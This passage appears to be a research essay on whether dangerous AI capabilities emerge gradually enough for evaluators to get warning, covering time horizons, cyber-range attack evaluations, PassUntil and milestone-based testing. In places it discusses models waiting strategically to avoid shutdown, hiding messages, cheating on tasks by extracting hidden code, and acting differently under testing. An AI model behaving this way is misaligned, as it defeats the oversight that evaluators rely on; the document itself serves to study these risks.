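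The researchers examined 38 trends and found at least one jump of more than ten years' progress in 20 of them, and at least one of a hundred years or more in 15. Some of these trends were too irregular for the researchers to be sure that the new point broke from the trend. Only 14 of the century-scale jumps were clear breaks, and they occurred in 12 of the trends (32%). Ten events produced these jumps, the same number of events that Katja Grace (2020) gives in her summary of the project, *Discontinuous progress in history*.

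Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per unit weight of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the previous rate, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable increased message speed by about 2,000 years' worth. But the rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition accuracy did not jump by more than that either when AlexNet, a well-known neural network, arrived in 2012, though the researchers had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison.

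These counts probably overstate how often technologies jump, because the researchers chose trends where they thought jumps were likely. AI Impacts therefore treats them as a loose upper bound. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumes for comparison that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, for a rate of 8%.

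The rarity of sudden jumps is much less reassuring when a developer is tracking many behaviours, because even a low rate can add up. In AI Impacts' data, about 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps. If a developer tracked 20 dangerous behaviours over ten generations of models, and each measurement had that same chance of a jump, there would be a 94% chance of at least one. At a tenth of that rate, the chance would still be 24%. The true figures would probably be lower, because related skills tend to rise together and the measurements would not be independent.

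The historical record also concerns performance, whereas the danger depends on what that performance achieves. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 200 points below an opponent should score about 24%, and one rated 200 points above should score about 76%. A program that gained 50 points a year would take eight years to go from the first score to the second, which is ample warning. A program that gained 400 points with each version would do it in one step, even though its rating trend showed no jump.

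### Whether the old tests carry over

Besides checking whether weaker models behave badly, developers can use them to learn how safety methods work and why they sometimes fail. Some of that knowledge may carry over to stronger models. In the online debate around *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, one critic of Yudkowsky and Soares accepts that settings where mistakes are survivable differ from settings where they are fatal, but thinks the two might be similar in the relevant respects. The critic gives the example of a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia.

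This is a fair objection to the general argument, because a difference between two settings matters only if it affects the thing that people tested. But the example is less reassuring than it looks, since Australia's mains voltage is about twice America's and many American appliances would burn out there. Engineers avoid this because they know voltage matters and can check it in advance. Nobody has a comparable list of what to check before an AI becomes much more capable.

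Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show which differences defeat the tests, and their critics doubt that they have done so. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) consider the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but fault its lack of evidence. Its defenders could reply that direct evidence about the later period is unavailable by definition. That is true, and not observing a behaviour is weaker evidence against it when the tests would probably have missed it. But the lack of direct evidence doesn't make the book's conclusion any more probable.

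### Warning shots

Many people who reject the argument expect a *warning shot*, a visible incident in which an AI does real but limited harm and so alerts people to a larger danger. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three open questions that their thesis depends on but that they do not settle. One is what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

Sceptics about warning shots accept that some models will be able to do moderate harm but not to defeat humanity. They doubt that such models would do that harm. A model that judged its position well would predict that a moderate attack would lead people to shut it down or supervise it more closely, so it would not attack. Gradual progress would then produce increasingly dangerous models with no record of harm.

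This assumes that waiting is worth a lot to the model, which may be wrong. Developers replace their models often, and a model that expected a successor with different goals would gain little from patience. If *V* were only 2% of *G*, the model should act as soon as its chances passed 2%, and nearly all such attempts would fail. Models are also much better at some things than others, so one might plan an attack skilfully but overlook an obstacle that stops it. Sceptics answer that a model could try to pass its goals on to its successors, which would make waiting worthwhile again. But this requires a further ability, which testers can look for.

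AI systems have already caused visible trouble before any catastrophe, most prominently when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Such incidents count against the extreme view that there will be no warning. They are weaker evidence about models with better judgement, whose attempts may go undetected.

A warning shot also helps only if people draw the right lesson from it. They might treat it as an ordinary software fault, or fix one weakness and leave the underlying problem unsolved. Researchers who exaggerate minor incidents could make this worse, since the public may stop listening before a serious one occurs. Developers could guard against both problems by deciding in advance which events would make them change course.

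### Why the kind of behaviour matters

The argument is weak for flattery, which works even in small amounts and which models attempt openly. It is much stronger for tasks that succeed only as a whole. For these, the first premise is true by definition, and the dispute is over whether testers can measure the parts. Coordination among copies of a model might cross the level just because there are more copies. Failed attempts to send hidden messages can leave no trace, and a capability that depends on one idea might appear without any gain in general skill. Deliberate waiting could make all four kinds of behaviour harder to detect, but none of them depends on it.

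## Tasks that succeed only as a whole

In an *all-or-nothing task*, partial success achieves nothing. A burglar who opens nine of the ten locks between the street and the safe leaves with no money. But someone counting the open locks could see the burglar improve from one attempt to the next.

Other tasks are all-or-nothing because people notice a failed attempt and prevent another. Presenting a forged cheque takes only one step, for example, but a forger who is caught gains nothing and puts the bank on its guard. Testers can reset a test and run it again, so enough trials would reveal a weak ability in the laboratory even if one failure outside it would prevent the model from trying again. Repeated trials work less well for tasks with many steps, because complete successes may be too rare to show up.

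### Many steps in a row

The simplest description of a long task assumes that it has *n* steps, that an agent succeeds at each with the same probability *p*, that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the task is then *p*ⁿ, the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues applied to answers a few tokens long. For a task of 32 steps it gives these results:

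| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 98% is a modest improvement, but it multiplies the completion rate of a 32-step task by 15. The effect is stronger for longer tasks. Going from 98% to 99% per step raises the completion rate of a 32-step task by less than half, but it raises the completion rate of a 320-step task 25-fold, from 0.16% to 4%.

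Long tasks are also expensive to run, so testers may run them only about ten times. With ten runs, testers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one completion only if the model's true completion rate is at least 26%. If the danger begins at a completion rate of 50%, the warning range is 26% to 50%, which corresponds to success rates of 95.9% to 97.9% per step. A new model can cross that range by halving its predecessor's error rate per step. Testers who counted completed steps would have seen the average rise from 4 to about 17 before the completion rate reached 26%.

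### Where the simple formula goes wrong

Agents can notice and fix their mistakes. Suppose a model fails at 10% of steps on its first try but repairs four in five of those failures. It then gets through 98% of steps and completes the whole task in 52% of attempts, instead of 3% without repairs. Recovery makes long tasks feasible much earlier than first-try success rates suggest, and it can also cause a sudden jump in whole-task success. If one model repairs nothing and its successor repairs four in five failures, both score 90% on a test that allows one try per step, but the successor completes 15 times as many whole tasks.

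Retrying the whole task helps too, if failure has no consequences. A model that completes 3.4% of attempts has a 97% chance of completing the task at least once in 100 attempts. Retries don't help if someone notices the first failure and locks the model out, so the same model could be anywhere from dangerous to nearly harmless, depending on how closely the target watches for failed attempts.

Failures also tend to cluster. Suppose that a model understands the task correctly in half of its attempts and succeeds at 99% of steps, but misunderstands it in the other half and succeeds at 81%. The average success rate per step is still 90%, but the model completes 36% of its attempts. Such clustering makes complete successes appear earlier, so a test of whole attempts gives more warning than the formula implies.

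A further assumption is that a model does each step as well within the whole task as it does alone. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated building blocks. In one task, a model had to find the two tallest blocks from noisy measurements and stack them. The researchers measured how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only job, then used a simulation to predict the height of the tower it should build with that accuracy. Most models built shorter towers than predicted, often because they took too few measurements.

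These models were available in spring 2025, and newer ones may be more thorough. If a new model starts to use skills that its predecessor neglected, it will complete more whole tasks without scoring higher on tests of the separate steps. Testers who rely on those tests would miss the improvement.

Finally, one step may be much harder than the rest. A model that succeeds 99% of the time at each of 31 steps, and 1% of the time at the remaining step, completes 0.7% of its attempts. Raising its success rate on that step to 90% raises the completion rate to 66%, while the average success rate per step rises only from 96% to 99%. Testers who know which step is the obstacle can test it separately. How much warning they get then depends on that step, and they may get none if it requires one particular idea.

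### Half-lives and time horizons

Most tasks do not come divided into steps, so researchers need another measure of length. METR uses the time a skilled person would take. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR also uses a stricter 80% horizon. The horizon describes how hard tasks are for people, so a model with a one-hour horizon may work for much less or much more than an hour.

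In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an AI agent faces the same risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. This is the *p*ⁿ formula with minutes as steps. A model with a one-hour half-life would have a 98.9% chance of getting through each minute, and would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

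The hypothesis implies that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The 99% horizon should be only about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a one-hour half-life would reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than a minute.

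If Ord's hypothesis is right, then as the half-life grows steadily, the success rate on any one long task stays low at first and then rises quickly. On a 20-hour task, a half-life of 2.5 hours gives a success rate of 0.4%. Doubling the half-life three times raises this to 6%, then 25%, then 50%. At the recent pace, three doublings would take about a year. METR's 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024, according to an estimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

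Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where *t* is the length of the task and *s* sets the scale. The risk of failure falls as a task goes on if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This suggested that agents, and especially people, that get through the early part of a task rarely fail later. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, found this convincing.

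But a curve fitted across many tasks cannot show how the risk of failure changes within one of them. Zhao (2026) proved this for the curves researchers commonly use, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half. It succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks. If the risk were constant at that rate, it would succeed at 7% of eight-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds at 29%, because nearly all the long tasks it completes are from the easier half. The risk therefore appears to fall even though it is constant within every task.

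Repeated runs help distinguish the two explanations. In this example, a model that has completed an eight-hour task once has a 57% chance of doing so again, well above 29%, because its first success shows that the task is probably easy. Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's data and found no evidence that risk falls within tasks. For the five leading models in METR's older data set, the evidence suggested that risk rises. This result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and in the newer data set the result varied with how METR had obtained its human times. A task's difficulty for a model might also grow faster than the time a person needs, which would look the same. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to find out.

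The answer affects how much warning testers can expect. A test of 100 trials on one long task can detect success rates from about 3%. If the danger begins at 50%, and better models only stretch the curve along the time axis, doubling *s* every 4.2 months, the success rate takes about 16 months to rise from 3% to 50% when *k* = 0.6, about 10 months when risk is constant (*k* = 1), and about 5 months when *k* = 2.

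Forecasts for very reliable performance are even less certain. Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's implies a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long.

By mid-2026, horizons had become hard to measure. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, when it counted cheating as failure. The model had, for example, extracted hidden source code that gave away an expected answer. When METR counted such attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. AISI had a similar difficulty with its own cybersecurity tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every run, so they could not show at what length the model would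 begin to fail.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The clearest record of partial progress turning into complete success comes from a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network on which testers let models practise attacks. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, intermediate stages that testers can score separately. Models begin with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it.

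Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps over ten runs but never finished. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete successes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten runs. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few runs, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that the newer one was better at this range.

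The simple formula fits these results fairly well. If all steps were equally hard, an average of 16 would imply a completion rate of about 21%, and a model with that rate would have a 9% chance of failing ten times in a row. An average of 22 would imply a rate of about 46%, which is compatible with three successes in ten. Step counts would therefore have given a useful warning when completions gave none, but anyone who started preparing when the average reached 16 would have had only about two months.

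The number of steps a model completes can mislead testers about what is holding it back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from this whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Checking where each run stopped would help, because a single hard step should stop most runs at the same place, whereas a general tendency to make mistakes should stop them at different places.

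An early obstacle can also hide a model's skill at later steps. AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part, so its failure showed little about what it could do to the equipment. The newer version completed the range in three of ten runs. A developer who had concluded from the first result that the model was bad at industrial attacks would have been wrong about the next version, which came without a new model release.

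Neither range had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Suppose a model succeeded at 99% of steps but each step also carried a 5% chance that someone would notice and end the attack. Its completion rate over 32 steps would fall from 72% to 14%. A model could therefore score high on an undefended range and low against a competent security team, and a small improvement in stealth could close much of that gap.

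AISI later built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. Counting only complete successes, the record went from none to all between Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

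Tests made up of many separate challenges show a smaller difference between the same two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that average success on a set of full attack scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success rose about 4-fold, which is a large increase, but one that can be explained. Sol could clearly do much of what a complete attack requires, but Zero Energy's pass-or-fail result did not show this.

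Abrupt changes in performance on a single task should not be surprising. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who analysed METR's data and found that a model's repeated runs at the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. If a model tends to solve a given task either every time or never, it may pass quickly through the stage of solving it occasionally, and testers may miss that stage.

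The Zero Energy result also has limits. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range had automated protection but no human or AI responding to the intrusion, and a configuration error let the models bypass the intended first stage. The error made the range easier than AISI intended and may have removed some of the steps that would have separated the models.

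### A task with nothing in between to score

Some tasks have no steps to count. Suppose a model must open a lock that responds only to a full ten-digit code, and it works out the code without writing anything down. Nobody can score a half-finished attempt, because the model produces only a final answer.

A task that succeeds only as a whole may still have gradual precursors. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, but the success rate can rise gradually, and this rise would be visible over enough trials.

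Trials are much less useful when early progress happens at tiny success rates. A model that narrowed ten billion possible codes to a thousand would have made as much progress as one that found seven of the ten digits. But if it guessed at random from those thousand in each trial, it would have about a 90% chance of failing all of 100 trials. Testers might instead look at the probability the model assigns to the correct code, much as Wei and colleagues used loss to find progress that exact-match scores missed. They could also start with codes of three or four digits and see how performance changes as the codes get longer.

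Both methods are harder to use when nobody knows the answer. If the task is to find an undiscovered flaw in a widely used cipher, testers can't track the probability of the correct answer because they don't know what it is. They can try the model on weaker ciphers, but the techniques that break those may not work on the strong one. The only direct test is then to run repeated trials, and if success depends on a single missing idea, every trial may fail until the model finds that idea.

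## Measuring progress below the threshold

A model that fails a task a hundred times in a row might have a true success rate of 1%, one in a million, or zero. Testers who can tell these rates apart may see a model improving long before it completes the task in an ordinary test.

### Sampling until something passes

The most direct way to measure a very low success rate is to have the model answer the same question repeatedly until one or two of its answers pass an automatic check. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, called PassUntil, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. If the model needs 20,000 answers to get one right, its estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000. Easy questions need only a few answers, so most of the computing time goes to the hard ones. Hu and colleagues gave up on a question after 100,000 answers.

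If all 100,000 answers fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.003%. In the earlier example, where the odds rise 4-fold with each generation, detecting such low rates would extend the warning margin from 2.5 generations to about 7.5. If the odds rose 40-fold with each generation, the margin would still be almost three generations.

To forecast from these tiny rates, testers also need to know how they grow. Hu and colleagues assumed that a model's loss on each token of the right answer falls smoothly towards zero as the model gets larger. The chance of producing the whole answer is then exp(−*cN*^−α), where *N* is the number of parameters and testers estimate *c* and α from small models. Each tenfold increase in model size then shrinks the negative logarithm of the success rate by the same factor. If it halves each time, and a model with 0.1 billion parameters succeeds 0.005% of the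 time, one with 1 billion should succeed 0.7% of the time, one with 10 billion 8%, and one with 100 billion 29%. In 100 trials, the first model would almost certainly never succeed, and the second would have only an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data, and used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how one with 2.4 billion would do. Their small models never passed some of the hardest questions, so for those they relied on the loss on the correct answer. Their best-known predictions came from fitting a separate curve to each question:

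| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Programming, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emojis, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract cites the 0.05% error, by far the smallest of the four. The other predictions are still good, especially for tasks where the large model succeeded less than once in 200 tries. But the target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one used to predict it, so this tests forecasting only over a small increase in scale.

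Some skills did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues also tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula predicts. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 samples, so even this very sensitive test could not measure their success rates. If growth accelerates, a developer that extends the trend from small models will expect the skill to appear later than it does.

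For tasks with many steps, the error should go the other way. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The easier steps improve quickly at first, and then the hardest step limits progress. A developer that extended the early trend would expect complete success too soon, which is safer than expecting it too late.

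Hu and colleagues suggest that growth accelerates when a model contains two mechanisms for the same task and the one that improves faster takes over as the model gets larger. A curve based on this idea fitted their data well, though they call their validation of it superficial. If they are right, measurements on small models may describe a mechanism that larger models no longer use.

### From test scale to deployment scale

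Rare successes also matter because deployed models answer billions of queries a day, while a typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what a model would do in deployment from its responses to a test-sized set of queries.

For each test query, testers estimate the chance that the model's response will show the harmful behaviour, either by sampling many responses or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful response. Most of these chances are tiny, and much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest. Testers therefore take the ten highest chances and convert each chance *p* to −log(−log *p*), which is much the same transformation that straightens the curves in PassUntil. The converted values rise roughly in a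 straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so testers can extend the line to the number of queries they expect in deployment.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-9-million chance of producing a harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-3,000 chance. The line predicts a chance of about one in 55 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and one in 7 for the riskiest of 100,000. A tester who sampled one response to each of the first 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful responses.

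Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by factors in the thousands. These large misses probably involved very small probabilities, because the average error in percentage points was under two. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

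They also tested behaviour in ordinary use. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about matters like gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts are most needed when no instructions in the small test made the model favour the harmful option. In those cases, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for a simpler statistical method.

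A model can be risky overall even if each query is unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 86%. The forecasts cover both this total risk and the risk from the riskiest query.

The method improves on simply counting failures, but Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. A developer with 1,000 test queries and a billion expected uses would need to forecast a millionfold increase. They also assumed that the queries in deployment would resemble those in the test. This assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the model, or if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. The method also forecasts only the effects of heavier use of the same model, so developers still need another way to predict what its successor will do.

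### Bringing the turning point forward

PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, which hides any early progress. It therefore cannot be used on the exam questions where Du and colleagues found a real turning point. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that can handle such questions.

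It relies on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, scores began to rise above chance in weaker models than before. The more examples they used, the weaker the model in which the rise began. They used this pattern to work backwards to the point at which models would succeed without fine-tuning:

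1. They took saved checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or close to chance on the task.
2. They fine-tuned the checkpoints on different amounts of data, in some cases only a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount of data, *D*, they estimated the pre-training loss, *E*, at which scores began to rise.
4. They fitted a curve to the results, *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*, which they call an emergence law.
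5. They extended the curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains, which gave a predicted turning point for models without fine-tuning.

They then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four tests, covering exam questions, maths word problems, common sense and grammar, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 of the true one in loss. This is fairly precise, since the models' losses ranged from about 2.3 to 1.6.

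To test how early the method could have worked, Snell and colleagues removed the strongest checkpoints and made the predictions again. For the exam questions, they could predict the turning point from models trained with 4.3 times less computation. The figure was 3.9 times for the maths problems, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. The maths figure slightly overstates how early the method worked, because one prediction made closer to the turning point narrowly failed.

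A fourfold lead would roughly cover the gap between full assessments in Anthropic's early policy but fall short of that policy's 6× buffer. It is also far smaller than the thousandfold lead OpenAI reported for GPT-4, but OpenAI was predicting skills that smaller models already showed to some degree, which is a much easier problem.

Snell and colleagues also made a prediction they could not check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, solved less than 0.2% of the problems in a hard programming test. Fine-tuning still moved the turning point in the usual way, and the researchers used the emergence law to predict that models without fine-tuning would reach it at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. This suggests that the method can be applied to harder tasks, but gives little evidence of how accurate it would be.

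Nobody knows exactly why fine-tuning has this effect. It may speed up a change that would otherwise happen in a larger model, or bring out a skill that the weak model already had. The second would be more worrying, because anyone able to fine-tune the weak model could use the skill immediately.

The method also needs many examples of the task done correctly. These are easy to find for school maths, but may not exist for a harmful task that nobody has completed. If they do exist, they might give the model a key idea that it would not have found alone, which would make the forecast too early. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

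### Starting a model partway through

Long tasks are difficult for both approaches. If a task takes an expert 20 hours, running it 100,000 times would be extremely expensive, and there may be few successful runs to train on. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Testers divide the task into milestones and prepare the situation an agent would be in after passing each one. They then run the agent several times from each state and multiply the success rates.

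Suppose a task has three milestones and a model passes each of them 10% of the time. It will complete the whole task once in 1,000 attempts. If testers run the whole task 100 times, they have a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and on average only one run will reach the third milestone. If they instead run the model 100 times from the start of each milestone, they should see about ten successes at each, enough for a reasonable estimate. This may take similar effort, because each run covers only part of the task.

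Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this method against the real rate of complete success on ten tasks. The tasks, mostly from a benchmark for general AI assistants, involved running programs or solving logic and maths problems. The researchers chose tasks whose parts depended strongly on one another, which should suit the milestone method. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times on each whole task and 100 times from each milestone, using the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead for easier tasks.

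The estimates were accurate when Højmark and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in the prescribed order. The true success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for just one of the ten tasks. When they judged runs by the final answer alone, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten, and the estimates were consistently too low.

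The models had found ways to succeed that the milestone method did not count. A programmer with several bugs to fix, for example, can often start with any of them. If a model completes the prescribed route 1% of the time and succeeds by another route 4% of the time, its true success rate is 5%, but the milestone method gives 1%. This is a serious weakness in a safety test, because only the outcome matters in real use. It may also get worse as models improve, since a more capable model may find routes that the testers did not think of.

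Milestone tests can also produce estimates that are too high. A model that passes each milestone from a prepared state may neglect some of the same skills when it attempts the whole task, as most models did when Everitt and colleagues had them build towers. Urging the models to try harder made only a modest difference. Testers cannot assume that this error will cancel out the opposite one, because the two have different causes.

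### Counting an expert's help

When a model never passes some milestone, testers have no nonzero success rate to multiply. For such cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed measuring how much help the model needs. At each step, the model generates several possible next actions, and the testers rank them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that should lead towards the goal, and the model continues from there.

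Testers measure the information in the expert's choices in bits. Choosing the action in position *i* adds log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits, which is 1 bit for the first action on the list, 2.6 for the second and 6.8 for the tenth. A model that needs fewer bits is supposed to be closer to succeeding alone. To turn the bits into a success rate, testers multiply the values of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) for all the steps, so picking the first action contributes a factor of 1/2 and picking the second contributes 1/6.

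Højmark and colleagues found that the resulting estimates had little relation to the real success rates and were far too low on every task. The formula explains much of this, because it halves the estimate even for a step where the model's first suggestion is right. A model whose first suggestion is always right could complete a 20-step task alone every time, but the formula would give it a success rate of about one in a million.

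Involving an expert can still bring out rare behaviour that random sampling would miss, and it works on tasks that testers can't divide into milestones. It can also show that a model can suggest every necessary action, even if it often chooses the wrong one. But the number of bits is not a reliable guide to how dangerous the model is, and the method is slow because it needs an expert at every step.

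Højmark and colleagues recommended that later researchers borrow from the statistics of rare events, where engineers have long studied how to estimate the chance of failures they almost never see. Some of the same researchers then compared six methods of predicting agents' benchmark scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). Some methods predict the score directly from a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human preferences, and then use that to predict the score. All six rely on trends across many models, whereas the milestone and expert methods are meant to estimate one model's chance of completing one task.

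### What a failed attempt erases

Even an accurate milestone test measures single attempts, and a deployed model may make thousands. How quickly the risk grows with the number of attempts depends on how much progress the model loses when it fails. In the preprint *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (October 2026) work out the consequences for tasks whose milestones a model must pass in order.

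Suppose a task has *k* milestones, and a model has probability *p* of passing any one of them on a single attempt. The model gets *B* attempts in total, each a try at one milestone. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs *k* successes in a row to complete the task. A run of *k* attempts can end at *B* − *k* + 1 different points, and the chance that every attempt in a given run succeeds is *p*ᵏ. When success is rare and *B* is large, the chance of completing the task is therefore about *B*·*p*ᵏ.

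If the model keeps all its progress, the *k* successes it needs can come anywhere among the *B* attempts rather than consecutively. There are roughly *B*ᵏ/*k*! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so the chance of completing the task is about (*B*·*p*)ᵏ/*k*!, as long as *B*·*p* is small.

A model is far more likely to complete a task with several milestones if failures don't erase its earlier progress. Suppose a task has four milestones and the model passes each with a probability of 0.1%. After 100 attempts, its chance of completing the task is about one in ten billion if each failure erases all progress, and about one in 250,000 if failures erase none. After 1,000 attempts, the chance is about one in a billion in the first case and almost 2% in the second.

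Whether a model loses its progress when an attempt fails depends on the setting. An intruder may have to start again if a security team notices it and shuts it out, but it can keep whatever access it has gained if nobody notices. Many tasks fall in between because they have checkpoints, after which earlier progress is safe. With four milestones and a checkpoint in the middle, ten times as many attempts would make success about 100 times as likely, compared with 10 times as likely with a full reset and 10,000 times as likely if the model kept all its progress.

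Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to results from Phuong and colleagues' original study. Two early Gemini models had each failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones in a task that involved implementing a research paper. The question was how many attempts such a model could make in deployment before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

If the true success rate at every milestone were 8.8%, forty failures in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of passing all four in a row is about one in 16,600. If every failure resets progress completely, a run of four can end at 166 points in 169 attempts, so the chance of success stays just below 1%. A more exact computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, the same forty failures support a limit of only 10 attempts, also at 97.5% confidence,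 because the chance of success is 0.8% after 10 attempts and 1.2% after 11.

The gap grows when developers want stronger assurance. To show with the same confidence that a model has less than a 0.01% chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failures and no successes if the model had to start over after each failure, or about 16 million if it kept its progress. Milestone tests can therefore provide useful evidence about a task that has to succeed in one unbroken run, but they require far too many trials to be practical when a model can save its progress and keep trying.

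The analysis also helps testers decide which milestones to test most. For example, a model might have to pass three milestones in a row, followed by a checkpoint and one more milestone. If it passes each milestone 1% of the time and has 10,000 attempts, it will almost certainly pass the last one if it gets there, but it has only about a 1% chance of getting through the first three. Testing the last milestone would therefore reveal little about the overall risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that when success is very rare and there are very many attempts, the most efficient plan divides nearly all the tests equally among the milestones in the longest stretches without a checkpoint.

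All these limits assume that a model is no more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was from the state the testers prepared, but the milestone tests do not check this. The limits still hold if the model changes its approach, provided that nothing it has learned or done so far raises its chances above the tested level. They could fail if the model learns from its failures or reaches a milestone in a better position than the testers prepared. The calculation also assumes that there is no other route to the goal, and Højmark and colleagues found the milestone method unreliable when other routes exist.

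Attempts might also succeed or fail together. Suppose that in 1% of deployments some favourable circumstance, such as a helpful user, lets the model pass every milestone, and that otherwise it passes none. If each test reproduces this mixture of circumstances, testers will measure a 1% success rate at each milestone. For a task with two milestones, they would calculate that the chance of completing it in two attempts is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, when the true chance is one in 100.

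## Why coordination among many copies can appear all at once

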